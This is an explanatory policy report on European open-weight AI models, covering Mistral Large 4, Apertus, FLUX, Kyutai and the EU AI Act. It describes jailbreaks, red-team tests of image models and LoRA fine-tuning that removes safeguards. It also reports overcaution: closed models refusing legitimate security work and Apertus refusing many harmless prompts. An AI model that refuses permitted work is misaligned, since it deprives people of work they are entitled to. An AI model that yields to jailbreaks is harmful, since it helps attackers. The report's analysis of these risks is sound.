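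Two events in 2026 support the argument. Nolan reports that the closed models Hugging Face's staff tried after the July break-in, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. The US order in June cut Anthropic's customers off from two models for nearly three weeks. Stock argues that nobody can cut off access this way once the weights are public. He is right about copies people already have, though a sanctioned customer could still lose updates and support.

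Mistral's best-known evidence is Large 4's score on CyberGym-E2E. Stanciuc explains that the test uses real memory-safety bugs from open-source C and C++ programs. Such a bug lets a program read or write memory it should not access, and an attacker can often use it to crash the program or take it over. The model has to find the bug in the source code, demonstrate it, and fix it without breaking the rest of the program. Large 4 scored 82 percent at the preview, which Mistral called the highest result of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero.

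Mistral itself says those near-zero scores come from refusals, so the test measures willingness as well as skill. The scores are good evidence that closed models refuse legitimate work, but not that Large 4 knows more about software flaws than Claude Opus 5.5. Refusals may also have affected the Chinese results, since the open model GLM-5.3 scored 29 percent while GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74. At the October 29 release, Large 4 scored 79 percent, level with the Chinese open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The three-point drop could be noise, or the model may have failed a few more tasks because of stricter refusals.

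CyberGym-E2E is part of the Cyber Index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Large 4 scored 51 percent on the whole index. The chart in Mistral's own announcement shows two Chinese open models scoring higher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57 percent and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56, although Stock called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". At the preview, Mistral had made the more defensible claim that Large 4 led the open-weight models developed outside China by a wide margin. Beam 1.0, from the American company Reflection AI, scored 34 percent.

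Other outside evidence is more limited. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that does a lot of work for the US government, ran its own test of source-code analysis and found that Large 4 matched other leading cyber models on recall, the share of known flaws that a model finds. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, which can waste a great deal of a security team's time. Mistral published the result as a testimonial on its website. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concluded that the Artificial Analysis results showed gaps in programming but supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity. It also reported that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, planned to test the model in depth.

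The defenders' argument is sound, but a closed developer could address part of it by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Mistral did during the preview. The developer would have to vet them in advance, because a company that discovers a break-in cannot wait a week for someone to check its credentials. A model on the company's own servers would already be available.

### Attackers get the same model

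Anyone can download Large 4, including attackers. Mistral acknowledges that, after the preview began, it noticed the model could help with attacks on other people's systems. It plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. According to SecurityLab, Mistral also reported that the model had refused the attempts to attack live targets that appeared in the traffic the company was monitoring.

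This is less reassuring after October 29, because Mistral cannot monitor downloaded copies as it monitored the preview, and an attacker has good reason to keep using the version with weaker safeguards.

Mistral replies that attackers are already jailbreaking closed models (tricking them into doing what they would normally refuse), so defenders should not have to work with weaker tools. But a closed developer can notice a jailbreak, ban the account and fix the weakness for everyone, so an attacker who knows this has to be careful. An attacker running Large 4 on rented machines does not risk Mistral noticing or banning them.

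A stronger reply for Mistral would be that Large 4 probably added little to what a capable attacker could already do, though this would be awkward for a company that presents its model as the best of its kind. On the day Mistral published Large 4, attackers could already download two Chinese models that scored higher on the Cyber Index, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less than a third as much per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. But if an agreement between Washington and Beijing stopped Chinese developers from releasing their next models, a future Mistral model could become the strongest one available to attackers, and Mistral could no longer make this argument.

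## What do Apertus and other public projects offer?

Unlike Mistral, the Swiss team behind Apertus publishes the model's training data and code as well as its weights. Apertus is far weaker than Mistral's Large 4, but public institutions pay for it and could decide how its developers release it.

### Who builds and pays for Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The federal government is the main funder of both universities. CSCS granted the project time on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecoms company, is a strategic partner. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

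The team released the first version of Apertus in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both models use all their parameters for every token. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 15 trillion tokens of training text include 1,811 languages and that about 40 percent of the text is not in English. Most of these languages supply very little text, so the count overstates what the models can do. The later training to follow instructions covered 149 languages.

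Training the larger model took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. It used about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), not counting failures and other lost time.

### What the team publishes

Besides the weights, data and code, the Apertus team publishes its tests and a charter of the principles it wants the model to follow. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples that taught the newer version which answers people prefer, and a saved model from each late stage of training. A researcher who finds a fault can therefore look for the stage at which it appeared.

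Before each release, the team tests by hand whether the model could help someone make weapons or abuse children. The detailed criteria are the one thing it does not publish, because they could help the people the tests are meant to stop. Hugging Face users must also accept a use policy before they download version 1.5. This lets the team send them updates, but it is a weak control because the Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to post a copy elsewhere.

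### Opt-outs and personal data

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect the file usually apply the version that was in place when the crawler visited. The Apertus team also applied the opt-outs it found in January 2025 to older crawls, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 had its pages from 2019 removed from the training data too. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* entry, the team published its lists of blocked domains, so a publisher can check whether its site is included.

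How much data a developer loses by honoring opt-outs depends on how it treats websites that have expressed no preference. For version 1.5, the team applied opt-outs to MINT-1T, a large public collection of web pages with images. Excluding the domains known to have opted out removed about 2 percent of the data. Keeping only domains whose robots.txt file the team had on record would have removed roughly 96 percent. The team chose the first rule, which assumes a website permits use unless it is known to have opted out. The team could not apply opt-outs to some image datasets because they do not record the page an image came from.

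Dongyang Fan, who contributed to Apertus, and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the sites that had opted out. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers excluded major publishers.

The team also removes personal information and toxic passages from the text. For images and audio, it mostly relies on filtering by the datasets' publishers, so faces and voices are less protected than email addresses. The toxicity filter's effect is hard to judge from the test results because the rates are low and close together. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, a checking model flagged 0.2 percent of Apertus's answers and 0.4 percent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

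### Limiting memorisation

A language model can memorise passages of its training text and repeat them word for word, which may infringe copyright or expose private information. Apertus uses a training method called the Goldfish loss to prevent this. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of this correction:

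loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where Gᵢ is 0 for a token the program skips and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens it keeps. The model still reads the skipped tokens, but it does not learn to produce them at that point. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap and will usually drift away from the original.

The program must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model would learn the tokens skipped in the first copy from the second. It therefore chooses the tokens with a hash, a fixed formula that turns the preceding 50 tokens into a number.

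To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data, each between one and 128 times. They then gave the finished model the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the real text. They scored the match from 0 to 1 using Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The 70-billion-parameter model scored about 0.18 on passages that weren't in its training data and 0.19 on those that appeared 128 times, so by this test it had memorised almost nothing.

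The method failed on some famous texts. Of the 10,672 passages tested, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Websites reproduce these with different line breaks. A single extra token changes the hash, so the program skips different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn the whole passage from several copies. The same weakness probably affects song lyrics and news agency stories, which many sites copy with small changes and which are often still in copyright.

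### Version 1.5

Apertus 1.5, released on July 24, 2026, extends the first version's training by 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. It accepts images and sound, can reason before it answers, and can read about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before.

The new version of Apertus is better than its predecessor on nearly every test, but the large model is still well behind the best open-weight models of similar or smaller size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 76.5 percent, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 89.5. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Apertus scored 70 and Qwen3.5 scored 96. Apertus did beat EuroLLM-22B, another publicly funded European model, which scored 69 on MMLU and 52 on HumanEval. The small Apertus compares better with models its own size, and was the best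 of those compared at following instructions.

Apertus's clearest advantage is in languages that commercial developers neglect. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual people to rate translations without knowing which model had produced them. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the small Apertus averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 3.5 for EuroLLM-22B and zero for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. For English into Dutch, however, EuroLLM-22B scored 85 and the small Apertus 74. The raters were members of the team and their contacts, but the gap in Romansh is too large for this to matter much.

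The safety results are mixed. The small model complied with 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5 percent when testers used human-written jailbreaks. It has also become too cautious, refusing 81.5 percent of prompts in a hard test of harmless requests that look dangerous, although some of those prompts arguably deserve refusal. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability. That defence weakens as Apertus becomes more capable.

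### Users and critics

Apertus passed four million downloads on Hugging Face in its first year, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million in a single month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived models. AI Singapore built one of the derived models for Southeast Asian languages, and chose Apertus partly because it could see exactly what data the model was trained on.

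The best-documented deployment is a translation tool for the canton of Ticino, whose staff handle confidential documents in Italian, German, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Artificialy, a local company, fine-tuned the small model, and the canton runs it in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the company's test scores: 90 percent before fine-tuning, 94 percent after, and 91.4 percent for Meta's Llama Scout. Artificialy sells the tool, so an independent test would be more convincing. The canton planned to start with about 100 employees.

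Ticino's earlier tool used Mixtral, Mistral's open-weight model. The canton switched partly because it wanted to know that its supplier had used data fairly, and Mistral had not published the model's training data. The difference between open-weight and fully open models therefore mattered in practice to at least one public body. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament.

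Other users have been less impressed. Within weeks of the launch, some called the model "unusable", according to Swissinfo, and an Artificialy manager estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers citizens' questions. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first, but still too likely to give answers that its sources did not support. Liip has not used either version for clients. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, though outsiders can look for their causes in the published training data.

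The Apertus team is trying to learn more from users. In September 2026 it announced that Proton, the Swiss company known for encrypted email, would share feedback volunteered by users of its assistant Lumo, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

### Other publicly funded models

Several other European groups build language models with public money or on public computers. Most focus on European languages, and none has published one as large as the bigger Apertus model.

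| Project | Developers | Size | Computer | Licence | Main recent release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | 8 and 70 billion | Alps, Switzerland | Apache 2.0 | Version 1.5, July 2026 |
| EuroLLM | Universities and companies, led from Portugal | Up to 22 billion | MareNostrum 5, Spain | Apache 2.0 | 22 billion, preview in 2025 and full version since |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 organisations, led by Charles University, Prague | About 2 billion so far | Several EU machines | Apache 2.0 | Reference models, 2025 |
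| TildeOpen | Tilde, a Latvian company | 30 billion | LUMI, Finland | CC BY 4.0 | September 2025 |
| Salamandra | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Up to 40 billion (as ALIA) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | Apache 2.0 | 40 billion, 2025 |
| Minerva | Sapienza University of Rome | Up to 7 billion | Leonardo, Italy | Apache 2.0 | 7 billion, November 2024 |
| Teuken | German consortium led by Fraunhofer | 7 billion | JUWELS, Germany | Apache 2.0 (commercial version) | Version 0.6, 2025 |
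| GPT-NL | Dutch research institutes TNO, SURF and NFI | First model in training in 2025 | Snellius, Netherlands | Own licence, with fees for businesses | First release planned for 2026 |

Apertus is the most clearly active of these in 2026. EuroLLM has moved its largest model out of preview. OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 and has three years to deliver a family of larger models. Its budget is about €37 million, more than half of it from the EU. Spain's government continues to back the Barcelona models through its ALIA programme. Teuken's original project ended in 2025, and Minerva's largest model is now two years old. However, some of the national effort has moved into OpenEuroLLM, where Fraunhofer and the Barcelona centre are both partners.

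GPT-NL takes a different approach to copyright from the other public projects. Its developers agreed with Dutch news publishers to use their archives and share licence income with them. This gives the developers a reason to control who gets the weights, so they would find a release limit easier to accept than the Apertus team would.

### Public supercomputers

Public supercomputers make these projects possible, because a university could not afford to train the models on rented commercial machines. Most of the machines in the table belong to EuroHPC, a body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers together. Tilde won 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI in an EU competition, about a third of what the larger Apertus model needed.

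Europe's public supercomputers are big enough to train large models. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 chips at once, while Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 newer and faster ones. At the speed per chip that the Apertus team achieved, all of Alps could perform 10^25 operations in about five weeks and 10^26 in a little under a year. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type and could reach 10^26 in about five months. These estimates assume that no chip fails and that efficiency does not drop as the number of chips rises, so the real times would be longer.

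The bigger obstacle is that scientists in other fields need the same machines. While the Apertus team was training version 1.5, another project took over all of Alps for about two weeks, and the team had to work in night and weekend slots. It also trained the larger model on only half the tokens it had planned, to save computing time for the next Apertus. Collecting data could also have cut off unrelated researchers, because downloading images from thousands of websites looks like suspicious traffic and CSCS risked having its shared internet address blocked. A government could give one AI project priority over climate models and drug research, but it would have to defend the choice. Lavrovsky acknowledges that the share Apertus already gets is debated.

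### How a release limit would apply to public projects

A government that funds a model can influence its release without passing a law. The EU competition that Tilde won required winners to release their models for at least non-commercial use or to publish their research. That condition favours openness, but a funder could use a similar one to require testing, a delay or private weights. A funder could also refuse computing time before training starts, when there are no weights to leak. Refusing computing time would not affect Mistral, which has its own data centre, and it might come too late for projects that already have their grants.

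The Apertus team could adapt to a capability limit such as limit A more easily than its commitment to openness suggests. Its manual tests can already block a release if they find a single risk that is likely and serious enough. The testers first remove the model's refusals and give outside evaluators the same altered version, as limit A would require. The team could also manage a delay such as limit C, because people could use a new Apertus through hosted services while its weights stayed private. CSCS runs such a service for Swiss academics, and Public AI offers the model to everyone else (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

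The published recipe is a harder problem, because others could use it to train a near copy of a model whose weights the team had withheld. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the 70-billion-parameter training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $18 million, which a medium-sized company or almost any government could afford. Whoever did it could leave out the Goldfish loss and the data filters. They would still need skilled engineers, since the Swiss team had to deal with crashing machines and faulty drivers, but the team has published many of its fixes.

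To apply a limit fully, a public project might therefore have to withhold its recipe along with its weights. That would remove much of what Ticino and AI Singapore chose Apertus for and make the limit harder to check. Outsiders can work out Apertus's training compute from its published code and records, but for most commercial models they must rely on the developer's word or on estimates.

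## Who else in Europe publishes model weights?

Most of Europe's other open-weight developers make image generators, speech models or small language models. The best known are Black Forest Labs in Germany and Kyutai in France. People can use their models to fake photographs or voices, but the models are of little use for the cyberattacks and biological weapons that a US–China limit would probably target.

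### Black Forest Labs

Black Forest Labs makes FLUX, a family of models that generate and edit images and, since 2026, video. The company launched in August 2024 with a team that had worked on Stable Diffusion, an earlier open image generator. It has about 100 staff in Freiburg and San Francisco and has raised more than $450 million, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The latest round, in late 2025, valued it at $3.25 billion. Fortune (2026) lists the American firms AMP, Salesforce Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia among the investors. A US rule on releases could apply to work done in the San Francisco office, so the company may be less free to ignore it than a purely German firm.

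FLUX makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Before training, an autoencoder compresses each training image into a smaller set of numbers, x. The training program then mixes x with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − t)x + tε.

The model receives the mixture, the value of t and the image's caption, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction, with the user's request in place of the caption. The autoencoder then turns the result into pixels. The company also trains "distilled" versions that imitate this process in fewer steps, which makes them faster.

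Black Forest Labs released its first two generations of FLUX in much the same way. It sold the best version through its API, published a large version for non-commercial use, and released a smaller or faster one under Apache 2.0. *Out of the Black Forest* describes this split for FLUX.1, whose non-commercial and Apache versions both had 12 billion parameters. FLUX.2 followed in November 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, which covers the largest open version of FLUX.2, found no list of training data and notes that Hugging Face users must pass an access gate to download the weights.

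| Model | Date | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | undisclosed | API only |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 12 billion | Non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | 12 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [pro] and [flex] | November 2025 | undisclosed | API |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | Non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | Non-commercial licence |
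| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Video | August 2026 | undisclosed | API |
| FLUX 3 Action | September 2026 | 7 billion | Open weights |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | Free for companies with revenue under $5 million |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | undisclosed | API, or a private licence for the weights |

Black Forest Labs has so far released the weights of only smaller FLUX 3 models. It published FLUX 3 Image Klein under the new FLUX Kommunity License, which allows free commercial use by companies with annual revenue under $5 million, according to the announcement reposted in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026). In August the company promised an open-weight version called FLUX 3 Dev. That model was not on its list of current models in early December, though the company had said in October that more open releases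 would follow.

Black Forest Labs earns money from both its open and its closed models. A one-megapixel image from FLUX 3.1 costs 1.5 or 3 cents through the API, depending on quality. Businesses can buy a licence to run a non-commercial model on their own machines. The company's *Overview & Pricing* (2025) listed this licence at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each further image, and barred buyers from reselling access through their own API. The largest known contract is with Meta, which committed $35 million for the first year and $105 million for the second, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025).

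Black Forest Labs also sells the weights of models it has not published. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers that model's weights to companies that want to fine-tune it on their own products and run it themselves. Whoever writes a release limit would have to decide whether such a sale counts as publication. If it didn't count, a developer could sell a restricted model to hundreds of customers, any of whom could leak it.

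FLUX 3 Action is the company's first open model for robots. It uses camera images and the positions of a robot's joints to predict the next motor commands and a video of their results. The robot carries out some of the commands, then the model makes new predictions from updated images and joint positions. On RoboLab, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects between bins, its fastest version succeeded 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 percent for the next best open model. Positronic Robotics tested it on a real arm, with an operator who did not know which model was in control, and it completed 28 of 30 attempts. These were easy laboratory tasks, but a test of hacking or biological skill would reveal almost nothing about the harm a robot model could do.

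### Kyutai

Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, opened in November 2023 with pledges of about €300 million from the French telecoms group Iliad, the shipping company CMA CGM and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It publishes most of what it makes. In 2025, some of its researchers started a company, Gradium, to sell voice models.

Kyutai demonstrated its best-known model, Moshi, in July 2024 and published the weights that September. At the time, most voice assistants used a chain of three models. One turned the user's speech into text, a second wrote an answer, and a third read the answer aloud. Each had to wait for the one before it, and the assistant had to guess when the user had finished speaking. Moshi doesn't divide a conversation into turns. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in a slice of the user's speech and produces a slice of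 its own, which may be silence.

To do this, Moshi treats sound much as a language model treats text. A program called Mimi turns each slice into eight tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possible values. The first token mostly records which speech sounds are present, and the other seven add the detail of the voice. One choice among 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a second of speech takes up

12.5 slices × 8 tokens × 11 bits = 1,100 bits,

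compared with 64,000 on an ordinary digital phone line. At each step, a network of about 7 billion parameters reads the newest tokens from both speakers. It predicts a piece of text, which is what Moshi is about to say, and a smaller network then predicts the eight sound tokens that say it. Writing the words first makes the speech more coherent. Because the user's tokens keep arriving while Moshi talks, it can stop when someone interrupts, or murmur agreement while listening. The shortest possible delay is 160 milliseconds, about the length of a pause between people in conversation.

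Moshi's weights are released under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows any use that credits Kyutai. Moshi is better at conversation than at reasoning, and in April 2026 Kyutai published MoshiRAG, which lets it query a text model for hard questions. Hibiki, which translates speech aloud while the person is still talking, uses the same architecture. Kyutai has also published Helium 1, a text model with 2 billion parameters, along with software to rebuild its training data in all 24 official EU languages. This makes Helium closer in openness to Apertus than to Mistral's models.

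Kyutai's releases in July 2026 included MuScriptor, which writes down the notes each instrument plays in a recording, and MIRA, which generates a playable imitation of the video game *Rocket League*. LLM Reference, a directory of models, lists a later Kyutai release, AURA 1.3B, dated November 20, 2026.

### Sexual images and cloned voices

An image model can make a real person in a photograph appear nude or produce sexual images of children. Black Forest Labs treats both as serious risks. It removes pornography and known abuse material from its training data, then fine-tunes each model to suppress any such images the model could still produce.

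Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports the results of about 3,800 attempts to get such images from the open FLUX.2 models and their rivals. Cinder, an outside safety company, ran the tests for Black Forest Labs. Its testers disguised their requests, built forbidden images out of innocent parts, and asked the models to make adults look younger. The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models, including Alibaba's and Tencent's. Black Forest Labs' fine-tuning had cut failures by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models.

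The comparison is useful, but the tests left out fine-tuning by the person who downloads the model, which is the attack that matters most for an open model. Users of image models often fine-tune with a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA adds less than 1 percent as many numbers. A hobbyist can train one on a home computer and post it online. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make this kind of attack harder, and the filtered training data probably helps, but Cinder's results do not measure by how much. Casper and colleagues' findings on child abuse images suggest that many people are willing to try such fine-tuning.

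Licences limit misuse a little. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence requires users to run filters alongside the model, and the company asks websites to take down services that break its rules. The 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model is released under Apache 2.0, which doesn't require filters. Cinder found the fewest weaknesses in the small models, which may have made the company more comfortable releasing one under a more permissive licence.

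FLUX 3 Image Klein is also small enough to work without the cloud, so the cloud-based enforcement that MacCarthy proposes would not reach it. It runs on a gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that a mid-range card generates an image in less than nine seconds.

The main risk with speech models is different. A criminal can clone someone's voice and impersonate them in a phone call to their parents or bank. In July 2025 Kyutai (2025) released a text-to-speech model that could copy a voice from a 10-second sample, but withheld the cloning feature "to prevent abuse" and offered hundreds of ready-made voices instead. Six months later it published Pocket TTS, a small model with 100 million parameters that runs on an ordinary processor. Users who run Pocket TTS on their own machine can clone a voice from any audio sample, according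 to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page.

Kyutai withheld voice cloning for half a year. It may have decided that this achieved little once other open models could clone voices too. Kyutai has no shareholders and no product to sell, so it had little commercial reason to change its mind. Voluntary promises by companies under pressure from rivals therefore deserve even less confidence.

The three hypothetical limits would hardly affect any of these models. Limit A depends on hacking and biological skill, which an image generator does not have. To reach the 10^25 operations in limit B, a model the size of FLUX 3 Image Klein would have to train on about 300 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as Apertus used, according to a rough calculation using the usual estimate for language models. Limit C applies to frontier models, and neither FLUX nor Moshi is close to the frontier in general capability.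 Black Forest Labs, whose chief executive Robin Rombach has urged G7 leaders to back open AI, could therefore keep publishing at its usual pace without breaking any of the limits. That would change if the US and China extended the limits to deepfakes, perhaps after someone used a minister's cloned voice during a crisis.

### Smaller companies, and those that changed course

LightOn and Pleias, both in Paris, train small models for specific jobs. LightOn sells AI software to businesses and has been listed on the Paris stock exchange since 2024. Its LightOnOCR-2, released in January 2026 under Apache 2.0, has 1 billion parameters and turns scanned pages into text. Pleias trains only on out-of-copyright text, openly licensed text, or synthetic text made from these sources. Its Baguettotron, released in November 2025 under the same license, has 321 million parameters. Neither company is trying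 to build a model that a limit on frontier releases would cover.

Britain's Stability AI did more than any other company to make open image models popular when it released Stable Diffusion in 2022. Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, is free for companies with revenue under $1 million. Stability has since worked more on tools for music and advertising companies. In February 2026, its rival Black Forest Labs described itself as the only lab in Europe or America still releasing leading open image models, but by October it was comparing its own work with Krea 2, an open model from a San Francisco company.

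Aleph Alpha was once Germany's main hope for a large language model. In August 2024 it published the weights of Pharia, a 7-billion-parameter model, for research and education only. Soon afterwards it stopped competing to build general-purpose models and concentrated on software for governments and companies. The American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI, which had helped to make the open Nordic models Poro and Viking, for about $665 million in 2024. Silo AI's engineers are still in Europe, but AMD has to follow American rules and can tell its Finnish subsidiary not to publish.

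### Building on other people's models

A European company can publish a capable model without training one from scratch. H Company, in Paris, makes models that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It built Holo1.5, released in September 2025, by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-VL, and licensed the 7-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0. Multiverse Computing, in San Sebastián, shrinks other companies' models. It replaces large tables of weights with smaller ones that give nearly the same result when multiplied together, then trains the model briefly to recover lost accuracy. Its HyperNova 60B, published in early 2026, is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compressed to about half the size. Multiverse raised €189 million in 2025, some of it from the Spanish government.

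This work takes very little computing. Fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^20 operations,

about one part in 30,000 of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A compute limit that counted only the new training would miss the result completely, even if the original model was well above the line. (The AI Act has its own rules on when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.) Compression also makes a model cheaper to run, so it can put a model that once needed a data centre within reach of people with much less hardware.

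H Company and Multiverse could undercut a limit by training existing Chinese models further. If a strong Chinese model came out the week before the limit took effect, a European company could train it on hacking tasks and perhaps bring it above the level at which Chinese developers had to stop publishing. The company would need skilled staff and good training examples, but not a supercomputer.

However, these companies depend on other developers continuing to publish weights. If American and Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, H Company would have to keep improving an ageing Qwen model or switch to a European one such as Large 4. After a year or two, staying with Qwen would probably leave it well behind the closed models its customers could rent.

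## What does the EU AI Act require of open models?

The EU's AI Act does not ban publishing model weights, but it places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Most European open models are well below that level, but Mistral's Large 4 is probably above it.

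### Which models and developers the Act covers

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. This is hard to test, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A language model with 3 billion parameters exceeds that threshold after training on about 6 trillion tokens. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

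Narrow models, such as those that only transcribe speech or read text aloud, are exempt from the rules for general-purpose models regardless of how much computing power their training used. This probably exempts Kyutai's text-to-speech models. An image generator such as FLUX can count as general-purpose because it can produce many kinds of images.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model and supplies it under their own name "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. When a developer uploads weights to Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not Hugging Face. When a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually its coordinator, which for OpenEuroLLM would be Charles University. The Act also covers developers outside the EU who supply the EU market. The Swiss universities behind Apertus could argue that a free research release is not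 a commercial activity, but that reading is untested.

### Duties of every provider, and what open source changes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting publishers' opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Article 54 adds that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

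| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

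Lawmakers exempted open-source developers from the technical documentation requirements because anyone can already inspect the weights and architecture, but kept the copyright duties because weights reveal very little about the training data. The remaining duties are light for the Apertus team, which already publishes its data and its lists of blocked domains, and heavier for a developer like Mistral, which keeps its training data private. But even Mistral only has to summarize the data, so a newspaper might learn which kinds of source Mistral used without being able to check whether it used a particular article.

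### What counts as open source

A model qualifies for the exemption if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, if its provider takes no payment for any of this, and if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The provider does not have to release the training data, so a model can qualify without being fully open.

Apertus and Mistral's Large 3 meet the AI Act's licence condition because both use Apache 2.0. That licence requires people to keep the legal notices, which the European Commission accepts as a form of attribution. Mistral also sells access to Large 3 on its own servers, but this doesn't disqualify the model, because paid services are allowed if nobody has to buy them to use it.

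The Commission gives limiting a model to research or non-commercial use as an example of a restriction that disqualifies it from the exemption, so neither Mistral's Large 2 nor the non-commercial versions of FLUX qualify. Selling a separate commercial licence for the same model also counts as taking payment. FLUX 3 Image Klein is free only for companies with revenue under $5 million, so it doesn't qualify for much the same reason.

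Most companies can use Large 4 commercially for free, but anyone who sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. This appears to be one of the Commission's disqualifying terms, which include "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases". Although its weights are open, Large 4 is therefore probably not open-source under the Act, and Mistral would have to provide the full documentation even if the model posed no systemic risk.

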